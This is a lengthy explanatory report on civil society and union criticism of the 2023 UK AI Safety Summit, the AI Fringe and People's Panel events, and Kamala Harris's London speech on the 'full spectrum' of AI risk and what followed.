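Predictive software uses past police records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. But officers record more offences in neighbourhoods they patrol heavily, so the software sends them back there and they record still more. William Isaac, who later commented on the UK government's discussion paper, demonstrated this with the statistician Kristian Lum in 2016 by running a published policing algorithm on drug offences recorded in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although surveys suggested that drug use was similar in both groups.

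The signatories called the practice "discredited". Four weeks earlier, The Markup, an American news organisation, had published evidence supporting that description. It checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. This is strong evidence that the predictions were inaccurate, but weaker evidence that they harmed residents, because a Plainfield police captain said his officers had hardly used them.

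Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned assessing a person's risk of offending purely from a profile or personality traits. The ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will occur. Amnesty International reported the same month that almost three-quarters of British police forces were using some kind of predictive tool.

### Small firms and artists

This is the only complaint on the list that is mainly about generative AI. Developers train image generators and chatbots on enormous collections of pictures and text, much of it copied from the web without permission or payment. A customer can then generate an illustration instead of commissioning one, possibly in the style of an artist whose work was used in the training. The problem for small technology companies is different. Few can afford to spend the tens of millions of dollars that a rival spent training a model.

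In January 2023 the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI and two other companies in California over the use of their work in image generators. The law remains unsettled. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of a claim against Stability AI by the picture agency Getty Images. Getty had dropped its complaint about training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain, so the judge did not decide whether such training would be lawful there. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

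The claim about small businesses is harder to tie to a single case. In September 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned that a few firms might come to dominate foundation models in the future. Investors and start-ups complained about the guest list in the week of the summit. Ekaterina Almasque of the investment firm OpenOcean told The Next Web (2023) that "shutting out" much of the start-up community was disappointing. In October 2025 the competition authority gave Google a special status in online search, which lets the authority set rules for how Google treats smaller businesses there.

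### Amnesty and the other statements

Amnesty also published its own statement on the summit's opening day. Sunak had recently promoted AI as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraud. Damini Satija, head of Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, replied in Amnesty International's *UK* that he was neglecting research on how such systems discriminate. She said the Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly targeted disabled people for fraud investigations in an earlier trial of such technology.

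Her other case was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Amnesty had investigated in 2021. Dutch tax officials used software to score applications for fraud risk and treated foreign nationality as a reason for suspicion. They wrongly demanded repayments from many thousands of parents, leaving some families deep in debt. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state was still compensating families in 2025. In Britain, The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the Department for Work and Pensions' own assessment of a system for vetting universal credit claims had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said that staff still made the final decisions.

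Benefits are a strong example for the critics because claimants have no other provider and the government was using the technology itself. Burke similarly said that public bodies were already "exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale".

Other critics focused on competition and openness. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, warned in *UK’s global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023) that relying on companies to regulate themselves could let a few of them monopolise the market. Mozilla published a separate letter on 31 October in favour of openness in AI models. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. Lewis Liu, who ran the software company Eigen Technologies, complained in City A.M.'s *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley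 Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* that large companies' lobbying had distorted the declaration and might stifle open-source AI.

The joint statement from groups inside the summit brought together organisations usually divided over the focus on extreme risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on those risks, signed it alongside the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. They wrote that only "a small subset" of civil society had been invited, and that their own views could not stand in for those of the communities affected.

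### What they wanted beyond seats

In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data called for a rethink of how governments make AI policy, at home and internationally, so that the technology develops in a "democratic and socially useful direction". He did not say what institutions this would need.

The unions had a more definite plan. Towers wanted regulation that strongly emphasised collective bargaining. A union and an employer would agree on how the employer may collect and use workers' data, when it must explain a decision, and when a human must review one. She argued that such agreements could be adapted to a particular workplace and to new technology faster than a statute could. But their reach is limited by union membership, so they would do little for a driver whose company recognises no union, and nothing for somebody refused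 a loan. In April 2024 the TUC published a draft bill on AI at work that would give employees and job applicants statutory rights as well.

The shopworkers' union Usdaw, which has over 350,000 members, asked for much the same in its *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023): legal protection, a voice for workers when employers introduce new technology, and safeguards against discrimination. It also wanted more retraining. Its general secretary, Paddy Lillis, pointed out that unions, employers and ministers had designed the furlough scheme together during the pandemic, so there was a recent precedent for inviting unions.

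The groups attending the summit asked for the most detailed set of laws. They wanted governments to enforce existing law first, then require independent testing of AI systems throughout their development and use, clarify who is liable when something goes wrong, and give regulators the power to impose sanctions. They also wanted any new AI institute to be independent of industry and to study systems where people use them as well as in the laboratory. The demands about the institute were the easiest for Sunak to meet without a new law, since he was setting one up that week.

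### The government's answers

Ministers and officials answered most of these complaints in public, though without mentioning the letter. Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer who had led the TUC until the previous year, asked whether the government would invite a TUC representative and whether the summit would cover hiring, firing and surveillance at work. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied on 26 October, before the letter came out, that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights". His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023), did not say whether the TUC would be invited. He thanked trade unionists for their contributions so far and said that the conversation would continue after the summit.

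Camrose also said that Britain already had strong protection for workers through equality law, human rights law and employment tribunals. But workers can't use those protections to challenge software's part in a decision unless they know it was used, which is why the critics kept asking for transparency.

The official explanation for the limited attendance was the small venue, which Clifford had said earlier in October restricted the summit to 100 guests, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. That explains the number of seats but not how the government allocated them. The day after the letter appeared, the UK government updated its summary of the pre-summit consultation, which counted 24 events and hundreds of participants. The six partners it named included the Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs, but no union or rights group. Participants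 had raised bias, job losses and deepfakes, so officials had heard the concerns, but taking part in a workshop fell short of the "equal seat" that the signatories wanted.

The closest thing to a direct reply came on 8 November, when the Labour MP Dawn Butler told Mian that some organisations had felt left out. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he answered that the division between groups concerned with present-day risks and groups concerned with existential ones had been "massively oversold". He said the organisations on the attendee list did not fit neatly into either group. Clifford added that one of the summit's roundtables had opened with a presentation on bias and social harms. Both men addressed the criticism of the agenda, but neither explained the lack of union representation that Bell had complained about.

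Donelan defended the guest list in the Commons the next day, after the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked why she had excluded the creative industries. She replied that the summit lasted only two days and concerned frontier AI, so "not everybody could be engaged and attend". She said ministers had met the creative industries at separate roundtables and were working with them and the AI companies on a code of practice (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The two sides never produced a code, and in February 2024 the government announced that they could not agree on one.

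On corporate influence, Camrose told City A.M. that he would "absolutely hate to see some sense of regulatory capture by the big labs", where companies steer their own regulation. He was presumably sincere, but the critics had asked for enforceable rules, and the government would not change its position on them. Donelan told MPs that Britain would "eventually have to legislate" but should not rush.

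## What did the AI Fringe and the other outside events do?

Most of the people who wanted a broader summit could not get into Bletchley Park, so they met elsewhere that week. The largest gathering was the AI Fringe, a series of talks and panels held mainly at the British Library in London from 30 October to 3 November 2023. Its organisers called it a complement to the summit. Connected by Data, one of the three groups that coordinated the open letter, used the Fringe to find out what a randomly chosen group of the public thought of the week. Other campaigners held smaller events that were more openly critical of the government.

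### Who ran the Fringe

The communications firm Milltown Partners organised the Fringe, according to the firm's invitation to a later Fringe event, *AI Fringe x techUK*. Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for other organisations, called itself a founding partner of the Fringe in *The first AI Fringe* (2023). It also called itself a "proud sponsor" on an invitation to a cocktail party on 2 November (Faculty, 2023), so it presumably put in money.

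The AI Fringe listed 24 partners in its own report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*. They included Google DeepMind, the consultancy Accenture and the law firm Clifford Chance, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Alan Turing Institute. Partners were not necessarily funders. None of the 24 was a trade union, although unions had been the largest bloc behind the open letter.

The organisers wanted to bring together industry, civil society and academia, and to give a platform to all communities, including "historically underrepresented" ones. They also wanted to improve understanding of AI so that organisations could benefit from it, a goal that would suit any company selling AI.

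*AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) lists the theme of each day at the British Library. Monday was about "AI for everyone", Tuesday about what AI safety means in practice, and Wednesday about biology, people, culture and climate. On Thursday, while Sunak met his smaller group at Bletchley, the sessions covered the future of work, law and bias, safety cultures, and information and democracy, according to *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD), a research centre in Cambridge. The government had left many of these topics to other forums. On Friday the speakers discussed what should come next.

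Some of the speakers were former ministers or serving regulators. Chloe Smith had met the heads of three AI companies with Sunak in May, when she was technology secretary. She appeared on Tuesday with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and was due to speak about work on Thursday, according to *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023). Officials from the regulators for competition, communications, financial services and data protection discussed their joint work on AI, according to the forum through which the four cooperate (DRCF, 2023). The Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity, also took part, asking how AI might help people who are cut off from digital services (Stone, *Have you had a play yet?*).

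It is odd that a communications firm and an AI company helped to run an event meant to widen a debate about AI companies. The AI company, Faculty, counted OpenAI as a partner, and its co-founder Angie Ma said the government was right to focus the summit on the most recent advances. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, said that narrow applications, such as forecasting when hospital patients would be ready to leave, were safer because they had "specific, predetermined goals". They may be safer from loss of control, but most of the systems the unions and rights groups complained about were narrow. A loan-scoring tool, for example, can discriminate even though its goal is specific and predetermined.

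Still, there is little sign that the companies kept criticism out. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data sat on the editorial team for the Fringe's report alongside Faculty and Milltown, and each edited its own section.

### What the contributors asked for

The report came out in February 2024, when the government published its response to the white paper consultation. It has separate sections for academia, civil society, industry and the People's Panel. The first three summarise what each group broadly agreed on, and the organisers warned that no section represented any single organisation's views.

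The civil society contributors were the bluntest. They wrote that strong evidence shows voluntary codes like those suggested at the summit do not make companies put safety first. They wanted an act of Parliament that would let regulators obtain information about AI systems and enforce their decisions, and they wanted the government to consult at once on a bill about AI at work.

Their most specific complaint was that the new AI Safety Institute's focus on advanced models was too narrow and would miss systems the government itself had just introduced, such as one that advised the public on pensions and tax. Like the groups that had attended the summit, they wanted the institute to examine systems outside the laboratory as well, because many risks appear only when people use a system in a particular place, such as a hospital. This point is sound, and it applies to powerful models as much as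 to simple ones.

The industry section, edited by Faculty, is closer to the critics' position than one might expect. The companies wanted properly funded regulators with authority to enforce the rules, and a practical way for people to seek redress over decisions made with AI. They complained that discussion of AI often focused on "exceptional future scenarios" instead of its effects on daily life. They thought the government should give priority to public concerns about present effects while also preparing for existential risks.

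The companies also had commercial requests, asking the government to describe AI as an evolutionary tool and to publicise successful uses of it. They suggested that better-informed users would reduce the need for "one-size-fits-all" regulation. That might work for someone choosing a chatbot, but it would not help a loan applicant, who has no say in which scoring model the bank uses.

The academics wanted more training for people who use AI, especially the police. Marion Oswald, a law professor, recommended laws defining which uses of AI the justice system may allow, and a body to oversee how police forces buy and use it. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London, proposed a "Weizenbaum test", named after the creator of an early chatbot, which would judge a technology by who gains from it, who loses, and whether society can reverse it.

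Stilgoe's questions were a poor fit for the report as a whole. The editors had asked industry, academia and civil society to write about regulation, skills and adoption. Two of these subjects are about how to prepare for the spread of AI, on the assumption that it will happen. The report had no separate heading for whether a police force or a benefits office should use a given system at all. If the companies' involvement narrowed the discussion, it probably did so through the choice of subjects, but the charities on the editorial team accepted the same plan.

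### The People's Panel on AI

Tim Davies of Connected by Data proposed the panel for the summit and the Fringe after hearing a podcast about citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which randomly chosen voters study a ballot proposal and write an assessment of it for other voters. His reason, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*, was that AI would affect everybody, so industry, government and "elite institutional voices" should not shape the debate alone.

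The Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lot for such panels, chose 12 members of the public. The selection was random but designed to reflect the country's diversity in age, gender and other respects, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*, an essay by the panel's organisers. The 12 met on Zoom for a two-hour introduction the week before the Fringe, and 11 took part in the four days in London. The Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two Cambridge programmes provided the money and other support.

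Hopkins Van Mil, a company that specialises in public discussions, ran the sessions. In *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), the company said it wanted members to be able to take part "meaningfully and with confidence". The sessions began with AI that members already knew, such as smart speakers, social media feeds and websites for job applications. Members then attended some talks at the British Library, tried generative AI tools and questioned experts. They also followed the news from Bletchley.

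One session was at the Hopes and Fears Lab, where a member of the public has a timed conversation of about 15 minutes with a scientist. The topics included health, work, creativity and truth. KCESP, the Cambridge centre that runs the lab, reports that several panel members called it a highlight of their week. Later the panel imagined what life would be like in 2028 if AI went well. Their answers included individual teaching, less screen time and more independence for people with limited mobility.

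On Friday afternoon, the day after the summit ended, the members presented seven recommendations. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, gives them in full:

- a global governing body for AI made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south
- a British system in which experts and interested groups supply evidence, and citizens then work with them and the government on decisions
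- public education about AI at home, at school and at work, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as the benefits
- training for workers, possibly from a fund that employers would pay into
- a continuing national conversation on AI, with the panel kept in being
- cooperation on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
- openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box" that records what a model does and that investigators can open after an accident

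The flight recorder is the best of these. It would protect a company's secrets in normal times and still let outsiders learn from failures. It would also suit a hiring tool as well as a frontier model. A minister could also put the employer-funded training scheme to the Treasury. The others mostly set out a direction. For instance, the panel did not explain what powers a global body would have or what would happen if its citizens and governments disagreed.

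The members also reviewed the Fringe and the summit. They were glad to hear about jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, and they approved of the Bletchley Declaration's recognition that AI safety mattered. They wanted to hear more about climate, who holds power over the technology, and current harms, particularly through social media. But they also wanted more on practical safety systems for AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

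That last request complicates the critics' case. One of the groups behind the open letter organised the panel's week, yet the members wanted more attention to catastrophic dangers as well as present ones.

### What eleven people can show

We can't infer what the British public thinks from the panel's views. Even if the 11 members were a random sample, a six-to-five vote among them would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points in either direction. Davies says they came from across England, which would leave out the rest of the UK, though the KCESP account says they came from across the UK. In a group this small, one person may be the only member of their age group or ethnic minority. The organisers acknowledged that no one group could speak for the entire public and that the members had not agreed on every point.

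Opinion surveys are better evidence than a panel of how many people hold a view, but a panel adds the reasoning. The civil society contributors to the Fringe's report said that a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and a YouGov poll, showed overwhelming public support for strong regulation of AI. The panel agreed. Its members wanted binding law with penalties. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one of them asked. They also asked why Britain was not doing more of what the European Union was doing.

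The panel is also decent evidence that people who know little about AI can form sensible views on it within a week. This matters because ministers and companies often treat AI as a subject for specialists. A facilitator reported that some members left with fewer fears, a more positive attitude to AI and more confidence that they could challenge its misuse. However, the facilitator ran the sessions, and there was no comparison group.

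The choice of material could also have influenced the members, since opening with social media and job applications probably made present harms more vivid than distant ones. Three of the seven recommendations, including the one for a global body, would give citizens a larger role in policy, which is what Connected by Data campaigns for. This does not mean that anyone steered the members, who may well have favored citizen involvement because their own week on the panel had been useful.

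### The AI and Society Forum

Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the social enterprise Promising Trouble, had given up on the summit by early October. She wrote in her newsletter, in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (2023), that civil society groups had spent the summer trying to make the summit broader and more transparent, and that with less than a month to go "it's clear that won't happen". Her team instead organised the AI and Society Forum, a free one-day event on 31 October. Monckton Chambers' *AI and Society Forum event* (2023) gives the venue as the Wellcome Collection, a museum a few minutes' walk from the British Library.

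Coldicutt argued that AI safety is mainly about power and influence, but that people treat it as a technical puzzle because those who care most about technology tend to be technologists. She wrote that whoever sets the rules for AI will be very powerful. If the rules are global, that power will be global too, and it may go beyond the limits that voters in any one country have agreed to. She therefore thought the question belonged to the whole of society.

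She is right about a large part of the problem. Tests can show how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people, but not whether the police should scan faces on a shopping street. Her argument applies less to frontier risk, the government's chosen subject, because public discussion cannot establish what a model can do. But how much risk to accept, and who should bear the burden of reducing it, are also political questions.

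The AI and Society Forum released its 154 tickets in batches for particular groups, so that people who were under-represented at the summit and the other events around it, including the Fringe, could come. This suggests that the organisers did not think the Fringe had entirely met its goal of giving everyone a platform. Coldicutt wanted campaigners and people with direct experience of harm to come, and planned to let attendees shape most of the day. The listed topics included policing and borders, workers' rights, privacy, education and the climate effects of computing.

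Connected by Data planned a session there called "Writing an alternative agenda for the AI Safety Summit", according to the organisation's *Data Policy Digest*. The government had already published the summit's agenda, so the session came too late to change it and could at most give campaigners a clearer idea of what to ask for next time.

### The People's AI Summit

The Citizens, a British campaign group, held an event that week called the People's AI Summit. To reach the delegates directly, the group also bought digital advertisements on 2 November, to be shown to people browsing websites in and around Bletchley Park. The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads Calling Out Sunak’s Fealty* (2023) describes the advertisements as AI-generated and says they accused Sunak of letting Twitter, Meta and other platforms set the AI agenda.

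The group's director, Clara Maguire, said she wanted delegates to experience being targeted with altered images meant to distort opinion of political leaders. This was a good way to demonstrate a present harm, though buying an advertisement does not mean that delegates saw it.

### Did any of this reach Bletchley?

The timing makes it very unlikely that these events changed the summit's main results. Journalists were already analysing leaked drafts of the summit's communiqué on 26 October, four days before the Fringe opened. The governments agreed the declaration on 1 November, when the People's Panel was still hearing from experts. The panel's recommendations came out after the delegates had gone home.

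A few people moved between the Fringe and the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute was a Fringe partner and also had a place at Bletchley. After the summit, Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre, went to a dinner for people who had attended either event, hosted by people from Google DeepMind and the investment firm Radical Ventures. Neff says the guests included Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Aidan Peppin of Milltown Partners, whom she counts among the people behind the Fringe. They agreed that much work remained. This is evidence of contact, and perhaps of good relations between people who disagreed, but not of influence on any decision.

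The organisers' one claim about policy was in the foreword to their report, where they wrote that it was encouraging to see some of the Fringe's issues, including bias, privacy and skills, reflected in the government's response to the white paper consultation. They did not quite say that the Fringe had caused this, and it probably hadn't. Fairness was already one of the white paper's five principles in March 2023, and the consultation closed in June, four months before the Fringe began.

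The civil society contributors asked the government, without success, to widen the AI Safety Institute's work to all kinds of models and the ways people use them. In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias.

### After 2023

The panel lasted a little longer than the week. Davies (2023) wrote in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* that most members had agreed to stay involved and that he was planning a series of Zoom meetings. In December two members, Sharif Hassan and Janet Wiegold, helped open a conference on digital ethics held by the trade association techUK. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, had told the panel in November that its presentation was the most important AI event of his week. Three members later joined a session with more than 40 people from 11 businesses in finance, healthcare and utilities.

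Companies listened to the panel, and some invited its members back, but this committed no one to act on its recommendations, which the government had never promised to respond to. The closest equivalents to the global body the panel wanted are probably the scientific panel and regular dialogue on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. Both only advise governments, and neither gives seats to citizens chosen by lot.

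The Fringe became a regular event. It returned to the British Library for half a day in June 2024, after the Seoul summit, with speakers from Britain, South Korea and France. MCTD's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024) reports that Neff used her appearance to call for more citizens and civil society groups to be included, much as she had the year before. The 2025 programme was longer and included a full day on 12 February, the day after the Paris summit closed. RAi UK's *AI Fringe 2025 Day 2* (2025) advertised a session there on projects in Asia, Latin America and Africa. For the New Delhi summit in 2026, the Fringe and techUK offered a panel discussion and drinks with people who had been in India. Unlike the 2023 Fringe, which ran alongside the summit, these later events mostly let people in London discuss decisions that governments had already made elsewhere.

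Connected by Data wanted future summits to routinely include panels of the public. Davies and his co-authors took the idea further in a study of how citizens' assemblies might work globally, introduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that few of the many ethical codes for AI had come out of a truly global discussion.

Campaigners in Britain are still asking for a permanent forum. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a standing, properly funded assembly to help shape decisions about AI in Scotland. It cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of UK adults did not feel they had a meaningful say in government decisions about AI.

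## What did Kamala Harris say in London, and what followed from it?

On 1 November 2023, the third day of the AI Fringe, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in south London arguing for a wider idea of AI safety. According to Bilbassy-Charters (2023) in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, she spoke for 15 minutes to around 250 people, including the former prime minister Theresa May. The summit had opened that morning at Bletchley Park, and Harris was due there the next day.

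Unlike the campaigners at the British Library, Harris spoke for a government that could act on what she said. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, and she had her own announcements to make.

### The argument

Harris began with dangers that Sunak had also emphasised. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that AI could enable cyberattacks on a new scale and help make bioweapons that would endanger millions of lives. She said people often called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they demanded global action.

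Harris did not mention loss of control, although it was one of the two risks the summit focused on. She also used "existential" loosely, since humanity would survive an attack that killed millions.

She then turned to threats "currently causing harm and which, to many people, also feel existential". She asked whether it was not existential when an older man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, when an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, or when a young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. Her fourth example was people around the world no longer being able to tell fact from fiction, which she suggested was existential for democracy.

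Harris concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

Harris named no real cases, but some existed. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters after software wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter's. They held him for about 30 hours, and the city paid him $300,000 in 2024. Two weeks after the speech, the families of two elderly patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, alleging that it had used a faulty algorithm to cut off their care. The company denied that the software made decisions about coverage.

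The example about democracy is weaker because nobody had shown that AI caused the condition it describes. It also concerns the survival of an institution rather than the ruin of one person.

### Does "existential" change its meaning?

Harris changed what she meant by "existential" within a few sentences. She first applied it to a bioweapon, which might threaten humanity's survival, and then to the loss of a health plan, which might ruin one man's life. An argument that depends on a shift like this is an equivocation.

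This matters because the reasons for treating human extinction as special do not apply to the other cases. Extinction is permanent, and no government could be sure of preventing it alone. A wrongful arrest can devastate a family, but a court can free the man and one country can change its own police rules. The second meaning also has no obvious limit, since an eviction or a car crash can ruin a life too, and neither is a subject for a world summit.

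The best reply is that Harris was disputing what the word "safety" covers. She said present harms "feel" existential, and each time she specified for whom. She did not claim that losing a health plan was as bad as a pandemic. Her argument also works without the word "existential". If AI safety means protecting people from serious harm by AI, and faulty or biased systems do serious harm, then those systems are a safety problem. British officials could hardly object, since their own definition of safety in September had included harm to a single person.

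Harris weakened this reply slightly the next day, when she told reporters at Bletchley that the definition of an existential threat "may differ depending on who is involved" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle*). If each person may define "existential" by what threatens them, the word no longer distinguishes extinction from other disasters.

White House notes for reporters, which Bilbassy-Charters circulated before the speech, give a better reason for the wordplay. Harris had "often asked: existential to whom?", and she wanted policymakers to consider whose interests AI served, who suffered most from its harms and who had been included in the discussions. The notes named workers, women, communities of colour and people outside the richest countries as groups that earlier technological changes had left behind. The idea is presumably that people who decide which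 risks count will overlook those that fall on others. This is a serious point whether or not losing a health plan counts as existential.

Even so, Harris did not answer the UK government's main defence in her speech. Sunak's officials agreed that bias was harmful, but said that other forums were better placed to deal with it. To rebut this, she needed to show that those forums were failing, or that one institution could sensibly handle both bias and frontier risk. She came closest with her plans for an American AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate dangerous capabilities and also write technical guidance for regulators on discrimination by algorithms, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023).

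Harris also disagreed with Sunak about legislation. She called the voluntary safety commitments that fifteen companies had made to the White House only "an initial step". Without regulation, she said, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, communities and democracy. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* contrasted her "more hands-on approach" with his wish not to rush.

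The contrast was smaller in practice, because Harris named no bill and Congress has still not passed a general law on AI. Of her four examples, Congress has done the most about sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, such images of a real person without consent.

### Her day at Bletchley

Harris was the last leader to arrive on 2 November, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023). She attended one session with other political leaders and a second that also included company executives and civil society representatives. At the first, she sat next to Sunak, who praised the American measures while a small press crew was present. She did not speak before the crew left, and the second session was entirely closed to the press.

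What Harris said in private is uncertain, but a White House official told reporters what she planned to say. In the first session, she would repeat her "full spectrum" argument and ask other leaders to stop lenders, medical professionals and landlords from using discriminatory algorithms. In the second, she would tell the companies to put the wellbeing of customers and the stability of democracies before profit. She would also say that no conversation about AI's future could sideline workers, rights advocates, researchers or the communities affected. These planned remarks were close to what the British unions wanted to hear.

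Between the sessions she met the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for about 20 minutes, and they mainly discussed aid to Gaza. Much of her press conference that afternoon was also about the war.

One reporter there asked whether the other leaders now leaned towards her view of the risks. Harris replied that the American voice had been "significant" and that the United States had made it a priority for civil society to have "an equal voice at the table". She thought it had had "a great impact". She did not name any leader who had changed position or any decision that had changed. The speech itself came too late to affect the Bletchley Declaration much, since drafts had leaked the week before.

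She also praised Sunak for including civil society in the meeting. She did not respond in either the speech or the press conference to the unions' complaint that he had largely kept them out.

### How people received the speech

Most coverage focused on the change of emphasis. The New York Times's headline, reproduced in the White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, was "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". But the wordplay on "existential" confused people. ETCentric's *Nations Sign the Bletchley Declaration in Support of Ethical AI* (2023) reported that she had warned of very real existential threats and that this summarised the prevailing view at the summit. It did not make clear that she wanted to widen the subject.

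The campaigners noticed that Harris's remarks resembled their own arguments. In its newsletter after the summit, Connected by Data quoted Politico's observation that her remarks "echo similar concerns from civil society groups".

Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) reported that the timing of Harris's speech made some executives and lawmakers in Britain suspect Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak's event. Two of its sources said she had also invited research groups to a closed-door meeting at the embassy that Wednesday, the summit's first day, so some delegates might have to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London company Builder.ai, said this "undermines the core focus here". Ironically, her meeting might have drawn away people with something to say about AI's effects on society on the day the summit discussed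 them.

British officials denied that they were worried. A Downing Street source told the Press Association that the government was "v pleased" with the guest list, according to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*. Someone in the technology department admitted to Reuters that "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early". *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister* (Harris, 2023) records Sunak telling Harris that evening that her speech had been "incredibly significant", though a host would be expected to praise it.

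The suspicion about American motives was partly right. The White House notes said that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI", and she told her audience that American domestic policies should be a model for the world. But she could have wanted the US to lead and also believed her argument, and Sunak had similar ambitions for Britain. The two governments' priorities had already diverged before she arrived. ITPro Today contrasted Sunak's talk of doomsday scenarios with the White House's attention to bias and lost jobs, though it noted that Biden's order also covered national security.

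The harshest review came from Angus Colwell of The Spectator, a conservative British magazine. His article, reprinted in The Spectator Australia as *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023), called the speech "14 minutes of waffle". He mainly argued that people already throw pensioners off health plans, spread lies and jail the innocent without AI, which might even reduce such mistakes. He also complained that "not everything is about civil rights" when badly programmed technology might kill everyone.

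Colwell is right that the comparison with human error matters. A facial recognition system that makes fewer mistakes than eyewitnesses could keep innocent people out of jail. But he offered no evidence that the systems in Harris's examples were better than the people they replaced, and the harms she described still matter even if they are familiar. His complaint about extinction is fairer, because Harris gave catastrophic threats a few sentences near the start and spent much more of the speech on rights, public services and accountability.

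Others later drew the opposite conclusion. In July 2024, when Harris was about to become the Democratic candidate for president, Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* cited the speech as evidence that she took existential risks seriously. The speech is weak evidence for either conclusion. She acknowledged the dangers plainly, but in prepared remarks on the day a close ally opened a summit about them.

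### Did the campaigners influence her?

There is no public evidence that the open letter to Sunak influenced the speech, and the dates suggest that it did not. On 26 October, four days before the letter came out, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) announced that Harris would use the trip to promote civil rights, labour rights, privacy and the inclusion of civil society, which were the main themes of what she said in London. Connected by Data was pleased with the letter's press coverage but claimed no credit for the speech.

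Harris's "equal voice at the table" resembles the letter's demand for an "equal seat at the table", but it is a stock phrase. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) also records similar wording from a roundtable at Bletchley on the day she spoke.

American campaigners probably had more influence, over a longer period. In July 2023 Harris had met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss AI. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document of October 2022, already covered discrimination by algorithms. Mozilla, the clearest link between the two efforts, signed the letter to Sunak, and its foundation was one of the ten that backed Harris's announcement on philanthropy. This shows that the same people and organisations were involved in both efforts, but not who persuaded whom.

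### What became of the announcements

Harris announced support from 30 more countries for American principles on military AI, a $200 million commitment from foundations, draft rules for the federal government's own use of AI, and the US AI Safety Institute. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (White House, July 2024) said that agencies had "acted boldly" since the executive order and her calls to action in London. The administration was judging its own work, and most of what the agencies did came from the order. Donald Trump defeated Harris in the presidential election that November and revoked the order in January 2025.

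The military principles were that governments should test their systems, train the people who use them and respect the laws of war. Most of the 30 countries were European, and neither China nor Russia was among them. By the end of 2024 more than 50 countries had endorsed the principles, which remained voluntary. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a separate declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

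The results of the $200 million are harder to identify. The ten foundations, which included Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, promised to support democracy and rights, workers, transparency, international rules and innovation in the public interest. The White House said they had "collectively committed" the money, but not how much of it was new. Each foundation makes its own grants, and there seems to be no joint public account of the spending. In October 2025 several of the same foundations joined Humanity AI, a five-year programme worth $500 million.

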